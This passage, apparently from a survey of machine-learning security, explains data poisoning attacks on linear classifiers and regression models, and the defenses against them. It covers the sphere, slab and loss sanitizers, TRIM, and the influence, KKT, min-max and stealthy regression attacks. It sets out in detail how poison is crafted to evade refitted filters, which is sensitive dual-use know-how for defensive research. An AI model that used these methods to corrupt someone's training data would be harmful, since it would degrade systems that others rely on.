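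The table shows a correlation, and its Adult row depends on which test points are used. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test points that the clean model classifies correctly. On all test points, Adult's first ratio drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, even though Adult resists attack. They defend their choice by arguing that poisoning causes new errors only on points the clean model classified correctly.

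An experiment on MNIST-1-7 gives better evidence that the width matters. Suya and colleagues let the poisoned images have pixel values up to ten times the valid maximum, without changing the clean data. As they widened the permitted range, the increase in error grew steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. They could not isolate the first ratio this way because adding clean points near the boundary changed both ratios.

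Sanitizers can narrow the region open to the attacker, but they can't do much about classes that overlap. On Enron, the sphere and slab increased the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 but left the first at 1.18. On MNIST-1-7, where the classes were already well separated, the same sanitizers cut the rise in error at 10% poison from 7.7 points to 1.0.

Better features may help with the overlap. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships using features from pretrained networks. Deeper networks and longer pretraining increased both ratios and reduced the damage. When they left trucks and ships out of the pretraining data, the correlation between each ratio and the damage weakened from −0.98 to −0.66 for the first ratio and −0.90 for the second.

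None of this proves that the resistant datasets are safe. For MNIST-1-7 with 3% poison and no sanitizer, the best attack reached an error of 3.6%, but Suya and colleagues computed an upper bound of 20.1%. For Dogfish, the figures were 8.7% and 34.9%. They suspect that much of the gap comes from using hinge loss as a stand-in for error. However, some attacks on Enron did less damage at higher poison fractions, which an optimal attack would never do. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a study of attacks on particular subgroups, acknowledges the same uncertainty about how far current attacks fall short of the best possible ones.

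*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies how dimension affects poisoning. In D dimensions, the gradient from a random honest example is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move. An attacker can align all the poisoned gradients, so each poisoned example can have about as much influence as √D honest ones. Hoang proves that, with H honest and P poisoned examples, the attacker can make any chosen model a stationary point, where gradient descent stops, once D reaches 169H²/P² and there is enough honest data.

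The theorem assumes that honest features spread equally in all directions, and it covers defenders who combine gradients with a geometric median or clip long gradients, rather than those who filter with a sphere or slab. Its constants are also large, so at a poison fraction of 3% it requires about 188,000 features, twice as many as IMDB has. Hoang's experiments with other robust averages showed serious damage at much lower dimensions, and the best number of features fell as the amount of poison rose. But in those experiments the attacker supplied gradients directly and did not have to find data that would produce them.

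### Which models an online attacker can reach

Many systems update their model as each example arrives. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study such systems in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, using logistic regression and filters built from clean data. They ask whether, and how quickly, an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream can move the model to a chosen target.

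Each update adds a positive multiple of y·x to the weights, so the feasible set determines the directions in which the attacker can move them. If the set contains a small ball around the origin, the attacker can move the weights in any direction. The number of examples needed to get within a given distance of any target then grows only logarithmically as that distance shrinks. A filter that only limits the length of x always leaves such a ball in the feasible set, so the attacker can approach any target. A sphere contains such a ball if its radius is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer class centre.

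An attacker cannot reach a target model if every feasible y·x points away from the weight change the attacker needs. In the two-dimensional example, the slab with threshold 6 keeps only points whose y·x has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, so every update increases the first weight. An attacker starting from (½, 0) can therefore never reach the reversed model, (−½, 0). The sphere alone does not prevent the attacker from reaching it, because the sphere's radius is 3 and each centre is only 2 from the origin.

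The sphere is even weaker in higher dimensions. In the 10,000-dimensional example, clean points lie about 100 from their centre and each centre is 2 from the origin, so any sphere that keeps a useful share of the clean data lets the attacker reach every target. A slab can keep 95% of the same data and still exclude the origin.

An attacker who cannot reverse the model may still be able to badly damage its accuracy. Points at (0.5, 5) labelled +1 pass the slab filter and raise the second weight ten times as fast as the first. Enough of them would turn the boundary by nearly 84 degrees. The resulting error depends on how much the clean data vary in the second direction.

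Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four datasets against an attacker whose target was the reversed clean model. The slab gave the most protection and could stop the attacker from reaching the target while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. However, they had compressed the reviews in one of the datasets, IMDB, to 100 features, which gives the attacker much less freedom than in the earlier experiment.

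Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible while the stream is running and supplies one example for every ten clean ones. With a single feature that determines the label, this attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The attacker can do much more damage with 10,000 features if each clean example has only one that is non-zero. Over 10,000 clean examples, each weight receives about one correction, of size at most 1. Each of the 1,000 poisoned examples can use all the features at once and move every weight by up to 0.01, for a total of up to 10 per weight. Wang and colleagues prove that if the filter limits only the length of x, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 99%.

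An attacker who watches the model can also adapt each new example to its current state. The certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes training on a fixed dataset. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive one that does. In their setting, the attacker supplies each incoming example with a fixed probability and must choose it from a fixed allowed set. Let λ be any function that assigns a number to each model. In the long run, the attacker's average gain is at most the largest value, over all models θ and allowed examples, of

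gain at θ + expected value of λ after the next update − λ(θ)

Once the process has settled, the two λ terms cancel on average, so adding them does not change the attacker's long-run gain. As with U(θ), every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and better choices give lower limits. Bose and colleagues compute these limits for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, and use them to decide how much regularisation or random noise the defender should add during training.

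## Sanitizers fitted to data that already contain the poison

The certificates in the previous section assume an oracle sanitizer, which knows the clean class centres. A real defender rarely knows them and has to fit the sanitizer to the data received, poison included. This refitted sanitizer depends on premise (3), that the score stays reliable when the defender computes it from poisoned data.

The earlier arithmetic for premise (3) compared how far a class centre moves with the sphere's radius. That comparison is less reassuring for the slab, because the slab's score depends on the line joining the two centres. If the classes are close together, a shift much smaller than the sphere's radius can turn or shorten that line considerably.

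### Moving the centre and turning the slab

In the two-dimensional example, the clean points are at the class centres (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the thresholds are 3 for the sphere and 6 for the slab. Against an oracle, a point labelled +1 passes only if its first coordinate is at least 0.5. Suppose the classes are equally common and the defender recomputes the centres from the poisoned data but keeps the same thresholds. The attacker adds 30% poison, all labelled +1 and placed at (−2.5, 1.5), beyond the centre of the negative class.

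The poison makes up 37.5% of the positive class and pulls that class's centre to (0.31, 0.56). This cuts the poison's distance from that centre from 4.74 to 2.96, just inside the sphere, and its slab score from 18 to 5.98, just inside the slab. The slab score falls to 11.25 because the centre is nearer to the poison, then to 6.7 because the line between the centres is shorter, and finally to 5.98 because that line has turned by 14 degrees.

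Every clean point still passes the sanitizer. Training can fit all the data perfectly with the weights (½, 3/2), which rotate the boundary 72 degrees from the clean model's.

The poisoned points help one another here, because each one moves the centre a little and makes the others look more normal. How far they can go depends on how many there are. If the attacker puts all the poison in one place in the positive class, these are the limits:

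| Poison fraction | Lowest first coordinate that passes |
|---|---|
| Any (oracle) | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | −0.3 |
| 20% | −1.4 |
| 30% | −2.6 |

Steinhardt and colleagues tested sphere and slab filters fitted to the poisoned data on the two image datasets where the oracle defence had withstood every attack. With 30% poison, their attack raised test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, almost all the poison sat at a single point, far on the other side of the opposite class's centre. The poison had rotated the slab enough to include that point, and the sphere was too large to exclude it.

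MNIST-1-7 remained safe at poison fractions of 5% or less. The highest training loss was 0.12, which corresponds to an error of at most 12%.

These limits are less secure than the oracle certificates. If the defender refits the sanitizer, each poisoned point affects which others pass, so the attacker has to choose all the points together instead of copying the single worst one. A half-and-half mixture of two successful attacks may also fail, because each relied on its own shift of the centres. The regret argument works only if such mixtures are allowed, so it no longer guarantees that the attack comes close to the upper limit.

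For a support vector machine, the search is still manageable because the attacker needs at most four distinct points, two in each class. If two equally weighted poisoned points with the same label both have positive hinge loss, moving both to their midpoint leaves the class centre and the total loss unchanged. The midpoint also passes the sanitizer, since the sphere and slab are convex for fixed centres. Two points with zero loss can be merged in the same way. Each class therefore needs only one point with positive loss, which damages the model, and one with zero loss, which only moves the centre.

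For a given split of the poison among these four points, the problem depends only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four points, the two clean centres and θ. Semidefinite programming, a standard technique, then finds the most damaging positions. Steinhardt and colleagues tried many random splits and kept the most damaging one. A random search can miss the worst split, so the true limit may be somewhat higher than the one they computed.

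### When refitting exposes the poison

Refitting can also help the defender. In the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian example, the poison at (2, 100) and (−2, −100) has an oracle slab score of zero, but it moves the class means to (2, 2.91) and (−2, −2.91). The refitted slab therefore measures along the direction (4, 5.83), which tilts towards the poison. Each poisoned point is 97.1 from its refitted class mean along the second coordinate, so it scores 97.1 × 5.83, or about 566. Clean points score about 17, give or take 7. Discarding the highest-scoring 5% of each class removes all the poison, and the defender recovers nearly the original model.

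However, the attacker had designed that poison for an oracle. One who expects a refitted slab can move the poison partly towards the other class, so that the two contributions to the score cancel. Placing the positive poison at (−50.4, 29.2) and the negative poison at (50.4, −29.2) achieves this. The class means move to (0.47, 0.85) and (−0.47, −0.85), and the poison is displaced from its refitted centre exactly at right angles to the new line between them. The two slabs now disagree about both attacks:

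| Positive poison placed at | Oracle slab | Refitted slab |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 100) | 0, keep | 566, discard |
| (−50.4, 29.2) | 210, discard | 0, keep |

The sphere also keeps the second poison, because the poison is only 58 from the sphere's refitted centre, while clean points are about 100 away. The boundary turns by 61 degrees, and the error rate rises from 2.3% to 16.5%. After the slab discards the top 5% of each class, the error rate reaches about 21%, because all the discarded points are clean and the poison becomes a larger share of the remaining data.

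Each class mean has moved by only 1.75, less than 2% of the sphere's radius. But this shift is large for the classifier, because the clean centres were only 2 units from the boundary.

This attack depends on a precise cancellation. If the defender refits the slab after the first round of discarding, the centres move again and the poison's score rises to about 11. Most clean points score below 4, so the second round removes the poison. An attacker who planned for both rounds could not do as much damage.

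### Why a cluster looks normal

The nearest-neighbour sanitizer has no centres to move, but it is easier to evade when it is fitted to poisoned data. It scores each point by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour, and the poison now counts among the neighbours, so six copies of one point all score zero wherever they are. In the Gaussian example, two clean points are typically 141 apart and a clean point's closest neighbours are more than 130 away, so the sanitizer would have to discard every clean point before it removed any of the copies.

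Paudice and colleagues had good results with nearest-neighbour filters on handwritten digits, but they trained those filters on trusted data, so poisoned points in a cluster could not count as each other's neighbours.

The singular-value sanitizer, which scores a point by its distance from a fitted subspace, has a similar weakness. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest subspace that leaves less than 5% of the data's total squared length outside. If many poisoned points share a direction, that direction accounts for a lot of the squared length, so the fitted subspace will probably include it.

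In the Gaussian example with poison at (2, 100) and (−2, −100), 60,000 poisoned points lie along almost the same axis. Their squared lengths add up to about 600 million, while the clean data contribute about 2 million in a typical direction, so the subspace includes the poisoned axis first. The poison then scores close to zero, while clean points, which vary somewhat in every direction the subspace leaves out, score about 23.

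Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poison, which weakens the loss sanitizer. It does much less against the sphere sanitizer, because a few points barely move the sphere's centre. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper about protecting deep networks, lists clustered poison as one reason that filters that look for distant points are easy to break.

### Two distinct points are enough

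For support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker who clusters poisoned points doesn't need more of them to do the same harm. The proof assumes that the feasible set is fixed and that the part of it belonging to each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Under these assumptions, an attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisoned points can also produce it with no more than that number placed at just two locations, one per class. The number of copies at each location may be fractional, but with dozens of copies, rounding changes little.

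The proof is based on the gradients that the attacker can attain. Training settles at weights θ̂ where the gradients from the clean data, the poison and the penalty on large weights sum to zero. Because the loss is convex, any weights that meet this condition are a minimum. A second set of poison with the same total gradient at θ̂ therefore produces the same model.

A gradient is attainable for a class if it equals the gradient of some feasible point in that class at θ̂, multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1. If the attainable gradients form a convex set, the average gradient of all the poison in the class is also attainable. The attacker can then replace all of that poison with copies of one point, and never needs more copies than there were poison points because the factor is at most 1.

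For the hinge loss, a poisoned point x labelled +1 contributes −x to the gradient if its loss is positive and nothing if its loss is zero. (A point exactly at the corner can contribute any fraction of −x, which does not change the argument.) Suppose m of the points have positive loss and their average is x̄. Together they contribute −m x̄. The feasible set is convex, so x̄ is feasible. It also has positive loss, because θ̂·x is below 1 for each of the m points and therefore for their average. The attacker can therefore replace these points with m copies of x̄ and drop the points with zero loss without changing the gradient.

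The argument for logistic regression needs one more step. Each of m points labelled +1 contributes −p x, where p is the probability that the model gives the wrong label. Let P be the sum of these probabilities and x̄ the average of the points weighted by p, so the total contribution is −P x̄. If p̄ is the probability of the wrong label at x̄, the attacker needs P/p̄ copies of x̄ to match it. Because 1/p = 1 + exp(θ̂·x) is a convex function of x, its value at x̄, 1/p̄, is at most its weighted average over the original points, m/P. The attacker therefore needs at most m copies.

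Without this argument, Carathéodory's theorem on convex combinations would guarantee only that the attacker needs at most one more location than there are features. The Enron emails have 5,166 distinct words as features, so the limit would be 5,167 locations, which would not restrict an attacker who submits 124 emails.

The convexity condition holds for the sphere, slab, loss and singular-value sanitizers if their parameters are fixed. It fails for the nearest-neighbour sanitizer, whose feasible set can consist of separate regions around groups of training points, but a cluster of poisoned points evades that sanitizer anyway. The condition also fails for word counts, since the average of two documents' counts may not be a whole number. For text, the theorem is therefore only a guide to finding good attacks.

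The theorem also requires a fixed feasible set, which explains why Steinhardt and colleagues needed four points where Koh and colleagues need two. Points with zero loss do not affect the model, so they are useless against a fixed filter, but they can still move the class centres that a refitted filter uses.

Koh and colleagues observe that deleting duplicates would not stop a clustered attack, because the attacker can add noise to each copy. The attacker can add a lot of noise before the nearest-neighbour score marks the copies as unusual. In the noisy version of the Gaussian attack described earlier, which still raised the error rate to 8.2%, two poisoned points are about 100 apart, which is much too far for a search for near-duplicates to single them out but still closer than clean points are to their neighbours.

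### The influence attack

The theorem also reduces the computation an attack needs, because the attacker only has to find good positions for two points. Koh and colleagues do this with their "influence attack", which starts from some initial poison and repeats the following steps.

1. Fit the model to the clean and poisoned data together.
2. Calculate, for each distinct poisoned point, the direction in which moving it would raise the test loss fastest.
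3. Move the point a short way in that direction.
4. If the point is now outside the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary gradient ascent, and step 4 is a projection. The attacks that the sanitizers had defeated also used gradient ascent, but they only required points to be valid inputs.

The direction in step 2 comes from the influence formula. Moving a poisoned point changes its gradient, which changes the fitted weights, which changes the test loss. Let g be the gradient of the average test loss at the fitted weights and H the Hessian of the training objective, including the penalty on large weights. For a poisoned point with positive hinge loss, the gradient is −y x, and the slope of the test loss with respect to x works out as

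(y/n) H⁻¹ g

This expression doesn't depend on where the point is, so every such point labelled +1 should move along H⁻¹g, and every one labelled −1 in the opposite direction. The two classes of poison in the Gaussian example moved in opposite directions for a similar reason.

Refitting the sanitizer complicates step 4 because the feasible set changes whenever the poison moves. The attacker can calculate the feasible set once and keep it fixed, or recalculate it during the attack. For text, the attacker works with fractional word counts, then randomly rounds them to whole numbers.

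The method is slow on large datasets because every step requires refitting the model and doing a calculation with H⁻¹. It can also get stuck at poison that no small movement improves, even if much better poison exists elsewhere. For example, a point with zero hinge loss can get stuck because the slope there is zero in every direction.

### Results on email and digits

Koh and colleagues tested the attack on linear support vector machines trained on Enron and MNIST-1-7, with poison fractions of up to 3% in the main experiments. They tested five sanitizers, one at a time. In each test, the defender refitted the sanitizer to the combined clean and poisoned data, discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trained on the rest.

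On Enron, 1% poison, or about 41 emails, raised test error from 3% to 13%. With 3% poison, it rose to between 21% and 23% (Koh and colleagues give both figures in different parts of the paper). When the attacker did not recalculate the feasible set during the attack, the error still reached 18.3%, so most of the increase did not depend on moving the filter.

The same attack had little effect on MNIST-1-7, which had also resisted attacks on an oracle. A refitted filter seems good enough for such well-separated classes at these poison fractions.

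The five sanitizers constrained the attacker to different degrees. Koh and colleagues used clustering to evade those that are highly sensitive to a few points, such as the nearest-neighbour sanitizer. Clustering alone does not defeat the sphere and slab sanitizers, so the attacker has to include them as explicit constraints in the optimisation, which reduces the damage the attack can do. This suggests that the simplest filters restrict a clustered attack more than some elaborate ones.

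Even so, the sphere and slab do not make Enron safe. Suya and colleagues later reached an error of 28.8% against both defenses with the same poison fraction. Their setup differed in some respects, but the result suggests that the influence attack is much weaker than the strongest possible attack.

Koh and colleagues also tried 30% poison on MNIST-1-7. Test error rose by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker calculated the feasible set only once, and by 7.5 points when the attacker recalculated it during the attack, so moving the filter accounts for most of the damage at this poison fraction. Removing 5% of the data would leave most of this poison in place, even if every poisoned point had a higher score than every clean one.

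The 7.5-point increase is much smaller than the 39-point increase Steinhardt and colleagues achieved on the same digits with the same amount of poison. The influence attack may have failed to reach the best positions for the poison, which the semidefinite program searched for directly. The thresholds may also help explain the difference. Steinhardt and colleagues kept theirs fixed while the centres moved, so bringing the two centres closer together lowered every slab score and let more points through. Koh and colleagues discarded a fixed share of each class, so their threshold fell along with the scores.

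## Why high loss does not identify poison

To find points with high loss, the defender uses a model that was trained on the poison as well as the clean data. The loss sanitizer was based on the idea that this model should fit poison badly because most of its training data are clean. But training also lowers the loss on the poison where possible, and poison that moves the model usually does so because the model comes to fit it better.

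In the two-dimensional example, the clean points sit at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Suppose training minimises the total hinge loss divided by the number of clean points, plus a penalty of 0.05‖θ‖². On clean data alone, this gives the weights (½, 0). The attacker then submits equal numbers of points at (0.5, 2.5), labelled +1, and at (−0.5, −2.5), labelled −1. All of them pass the oracle sphere and slab defences.

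| Poison fraction | Fitted weights | Turn of the boundary | Loss on each poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | (0.5, 0) | 0° | 0.75 |
| 0.3% | (0.5, 0.075) | 9° | 0.56 |
| 0.6% | (0.5, 0.15) | 17° | 0.38 |
| 0.9% | (0.5, 0.225) | 24° | 0.19 |
| 1.2% or more | (0.5, 0.3) | 31° | 0 |

The clean points have zero loss in every row. The poison's loss is highest when it has barely moved the model. Once the poison has turned the boundary as far as it can from this position, no loss threshold can separate the poison from the clean data.

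A model trained only on clean data would still reveal the poison. Let θ_c be the weights that training finds on clean data and θ_p the weights it finds on the mixture. Write L(θ) for the average clean loss plus the penalty, and P(θ) for the average loss on the poison. Training on the mixture prefers θ_p to θ_c, so

L(θ_p) + εP(θ_p) ≤ L(θ_c) + εP(θ_c)

Losses are never negative, so L can rise by at most εP(θ_c). To raise L by 0.15 with a 3% poison fraction, the attacker needs poison with an average loss of at least 5 under the clean model θ_c. Poison that badly damages the training fit therefore has high loss under θ_c, but a defender without trusted data can't compute θ_c.

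### Decoy parameters

The influence attack relied on clustering to make the model fit the poison, without explicitly requiring the poison to have low loss. Koh and colleagues admit that this depends partly on luck. On Enron, the loss sanitizer reduced the error the attack caused by a few percentage points, mainly because the attacker had to round word counts at random. A fractional count of 0.01 occasionally becomes 1, and if the word has a large weight, the loss on that email rises sharply.

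An attacker who tries to guarantee that the poison has low loss faces the same circularity as the defender, because the poison needs low loss under the final model, which depends on the poison. If the attacker instead requires low loss under the current model at every step, the poison can hardly change the model.

Koh and colleagues' solution is for the attacker to first choose the model that the defender should end up learning. Its weights, which they call decoy parameters (θ_d), have high test error. The attacker can then require each poisoned point to have low loss under θ_d. For the hinge loss, this is a linear constraint on x. If the attack works, the defender's model will be close to θ_d, so the loss sanitizer will also give the poison low scores.

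Decoy parameters must fit the clean data well. The inequality above applies to them too, so L(θ_d) can exceed L(θ_c) by at most ε times the poison's loss under the clean model. If the gap is larger, other weights have a lower total loss, and training will reach those instead.

Weights can fit the clean data well and still have high test error, because a small change in hinge loss can turn a correct prediction into an error. A point just on the correct side of the boundary, with y θ·x = 0.1, has a loss of 0.9. If the boundary moves so that y θ·x = −0.1, the loss rises only to 1.1, but the model now misclassifies the point. A decoy can therefore cause many errors while raising the loss only slightly if many points lie near the boundary, as they do in Enron and IMDB.

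To find such weights, Koh and colleagues take test points that the clean model already fits badly, flip their labels, add copies of them to the clean training data, and train on the result. The attacker never submits these flipped points and uses them only to produce a candidate for θ_d. If there are m flipped copies and n clean points, then

L(θ_d) ≤ L(θ_c) + (m/n) × (average loss of the clean model on the flipped points)

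The same argument applies with the flipped points in place of the poison. The added term is small if m is small and the clean model fits the flipped points well, which it tends to do because it fitted them badly under their original labels. Different choices of flipped points give different decoys. Koh and colleagues kept 48 candidate decoys for Enron and 18 for IMDB, built an attack for each, and used the attack that did the most damage.

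### The KKT attack

Fixing θ_d removes the inner level of the attacker's two-level problem, so the attacker no longer has to retrain the model after every change to the poison. The attacker only has to find poison that makes θ_d the result of training. The condition for this is the one used in the proof that two locations are enough, namely that the gradients at θ_d sum to zero:

g(θ_d) + λθ_d + (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) = 0

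Here g(θ_d) is the average gradient on the clean data, λθ_d comes from the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², and the sum runs over the poisoned points. The first two terms don't depend on the poison, so the attacker can calculate them once. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the general form of this test for an optimum.

By the same theorem, the attacker needs only one location per class. Let a fraction ε₊ of the poison sit at x₊ and a fraction ε₋ at x₋, both relative to the number of clean points. For the hinge loss, the condition becomes

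ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = g(θ_d) + λθ_d

provided neither point lies so far on the correct side that it has no gradient. The attacker looks for feasible points that bring the two sides as close together as possible. For a given split between the classes, this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

The two-dimensional example satisfies this condition. Its penalty corresponds to λ = 0.1, and θ_d = (0.5, 0.3), so the second coordinate of λθ_d is 0.03. The clean points have a second coordinate of zero and contribute nothing to this value, so poison at height 2.5 must make up 0.03/2.5 = 1.2% of the data, as shown in the last row of the table.

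The condition also rules out decoys at which the clean gradient is large, because its left side can be no longer than ε times the length of the longest feasible feature vector. Koh and colleagues found that the attacker doesn't have to reach the decoy exactly, and that aiming at an unattainable decoy with very high test error sometimes did more damage than reaching a decoy with modest test error.

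### The min-max attack

The attack that came with Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate maximises the combined loss on clean data and poison. When the poison fraction is small, this loss can be high only because the model fits the clean data and not the poison. Test error therefore stays low, and the loss sanitizer then discards the poison.

Koh and colleagues correct this by also requiring each poisoned point to have low loss under the decoy parameters θ_d. In each round, the attacker now considers only points that the decoy fits well and picks the one that the current model fits worst. This point pulls the model towards the decoy, and the point's loss falls as the model gets closer.

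They tested both attacks on the two text datasets, with a poison fraction of 3% and the same five refitted sanitizers as before. The errors below are the lowest across the five, so each attack's error was at least this high whichever sanitizer the defender chose.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
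| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The decoy makes the min-max attack much more effective. Without it, the loss sanitizer held the error on Enron to 10.0%, which is more than three times the clean error but less than half the error under the full attack. The loss sanitizer therefore prevents much of the damage when the attacker ignores the sanitizer.

The min-max attack also extends to more than two classes. With k classes an attacker may need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits, and the KKT attack would have to search over every way of dividing the poison among them. The min-max attack avoids this search by choosing a label in each round. On the ten digits, it raised error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss sanitizer and to 15.2% against the sphere. Its main restriction is that it suits only indiscriminate attacks, because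 it uses training loss as a stand-in for test loss, whereas the KKT attack can aim at any model the attacker chooses.

### When the defender trains differently

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows how the defender trains. To see how much this matters, Koh and colleagues built the Enron attacks for a support vector machine trained to its exact optimum, then changed how the defender trained. In one test, the defender used a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which only approximates the optimum. In another, the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss.

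The loss sanitizer now significantly reduced the damage from all three attacks, but they stayed effective against the sphere, slab, singular-value and nearest-neighbour sanitizers. Those four score a point by its position, so changing the training procedure doesn't change which points they discard. The loss sanitizer's scores depend on the trained model, and poison designed to have low loss under one model may have much higher loss under another.

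This is the best evidence for the loss sanitizer, but the protection depends on the attacker guessing the defender's model wrong. Koh and colleagues expect that an unsure attacker could leave some room for error by requiring the poison to have a lower loss under the decoy. They did not measure how much of the damage this would restore.

### Regularisation

A penalty on large weights limits how far any one point can move the model, so a stronger penalty looks like a simple defence. In the two-dimensional example with 1.2% poison, tripling the penalty cuts the second weight from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the loss on each poisoned point from zero to 0.5, which makes the poison easier to detect.

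On Enron, by contrast, test error with the sphere sanitizer generally rose as the defender's penalty grew. Koh and colleagues kept the poison fixed and varied the penalty from a tenth to ten times the value the attacker expected. The sphere discards the same points whatever the penalty is, so the increase in error must have come from training.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to the model being less able to fit clean and poisoned points together. In the sphere-and-slab example, the weights (2, 0) protected the model completely, but a strong penalty rules out weights that large. The poison then keeps a positive loss and continues to influence the weights, and the model can reduce that loss only by fitting the clean data less well.

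The result also suggests that these attacks don't work by making the model overfit. If they did, stronger regularisation would have weakened them. But Suya and colleagues' attack on Dogfish did exploit overfitting, so the right amount of regularisation may depend on the dataset.

Weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. When the penalty was a tenth of what the attacker expected, the influence attack caused less than 10% error against the sphere, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. A stronger penalty could help a defender who used the loss sanitizer, because it moved the model away from the one the attacker had designed the poison for. The exception was the min-max attack, which at first became more effective against that sanitizer as the penalty grew. Koh and colleagues suspect that the attack's stricter loss limit gave it more room for error.

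### Trimming in regression

The same circularity arises in regression, where the model predicts a number and its loss on a point is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The standard defence is TRIM, the filter from the first section that repeatedly refits a model to the points with the smallest errors. The defender guesses the poison fraction, ε̂, and TRIM starts from a random subset containing 1/(1 + ε̂) of the data. Each later round selects the same number of points from the whole dataset, so a point left out of one round can return in the next.

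Neither reselecting the points nor refitting the model can increase the total loss on the points kept, so the process converges. TRIM improves on the loss sanitizer because it doesn't have to rely on a model trained on all the poison. If an early round removes some of the poison, the next model is less distorted and may make more of the remaining poison detectable.

TRIM works well when the poison has extreme values. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tests it against the Flip attack, which takes realistic records and moves the value to be predicted to the opposite end of its permitted range. Across 26 datasets, 4% poison roughly doubled the mean squared error of most of the seven regression methods. TRIM was effective even when the researchers fixed its estimate of the poison rate at 14%.

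If the guess ε̂ is too low, TRIM leaves some poison in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data. The researchers therefore propose iTrim, which tries a series of increasing guesses and stops when the training loss no longer drops sharply. On a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with 4% poison, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude when the guess reached 4% and changed little after that.

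The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so one dishonest contributor could plausibly supply 2%. With 2% poison, the median error across the seven methods rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by 21%. After iTrim, the median error was 8.51.

iTrim can find the poison fraction only because Flip's points have enormous losses. If the poison has ordinary losses, removing it causes no sudden drop in loss, and trimming can even increase the damage. For example, suppose the defender wants to estimate the mean of clean values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker supplies 20% of all the data, and every poisoned value is 1. With no defence, the estimate is 0.20.

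When TRIM is given the correct number of poisoned points, it keeps the 80% of values closest to its current estimate. It starts from an estimate of about 0.20 and discards values more than 1.17 away. The poison is only 0.8 away, so TRIM keeps all of it and discards only clean values. Because the estimate has already moved up, TRIM discards about twice as many low values as high ones, which raises the estimate to 0.34. Further rounds raise it to 0.44, more than double the estimate with no defence.

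### Stealth as a second objective

Until recently, most attacks on regression aimed only at damage, so the tests of TRIM and similar defences used poison that was easy to see. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the attacker a second objective, which is to avoid detection. The attacker maximises

α × (error on held-out data) − (1 − α) × (detection risk)

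after scaling the two terms to comparable sizes. At α = 1 only damage counts, and lower values put more weight on stealth.

The detection risk depends on how far a poisoned point lies from the regression line fitted to clean data. Let r be that distance, measured along the value to be predicted, and σ the typical distance of clean points. For a single poisoned point, the risk is proportional to

(r² − σ²)²

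This is zero when the point lies exactly σ above or below the line, and it grows quickly further out. If the clean noise is Gaussian, about a third of clean points lie more than σ from the line, so a filter that discards the worst-fitted points will remove many clean points before it removes poison placed at σ. A point on the line would be even harder to detect but would do little harm, and under this formula the attacker has no reason to put poison there.

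Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran the attack on linear regression and small neural networks, using data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. They tested the neural networks only on the loan and heart disease data. The attacker did not know which defence the victim used and designed the poison for an undefended model. Poison made up between 0% and 45% of the training set. The researchers have in mind data from sensors, where an attacker might reach the higher shares because many devices from one supplier may have the same security flaw. Such shares would be unrealistic for email.

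Stealth reduced the damage to undefended models, but it reduced the benefit of the defences even more. With α = 0.1, most of them left the model with a larger error than no defence. These defences included TRIM, Huber regression (which limits the effect of large errors) and SEVER, a filter based on gradients. Flip had barely affected Huber regression on the warfarin data, raising its error only from 8.40 to 8.46. Against the 2026 attack, Huber regression performed poorly on every dataset except appliances, even when the attacker cared only about damage.

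The comparison is somewhat unfair to defences that need a guess of the poison fraction. The researchers made these defences reject 40% of the data in every test, even when there was little or no poison, and discarding so many clean points can itself increase error. But a wrong guess doesn't explain every failure. In a synthetic example, the researchers told TRIM exactly how many points to remove, and it still began to miss poison when poison made up about 24% of the training set (a poison fraction of 32%). They believe the model had by then moved so far that the clean points had errors as large as the poison's.

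### BayesClean

As an alternative, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which needs neither a guess of the poison fraction nor any trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each point a predicted value μ and a standard deviation s for that prediction. The variance s² is the sum of the estimated noise in the data and the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean keeps points whose true values lie within a fixed number of standard deviations of μ, and the defender trains on those. (The paper describes the rule this way, but its formula compares absolute values, which gives an interval centred on zero instead of μ.)

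With clean data, uncertainty about the weights shrinks as points are added. Poison that follows a different pattern increases the estimated noise, so s grows and the interval widens. The number of points BayesClean discards therefore depends on the data, whereas TRIM discards a fixed share.

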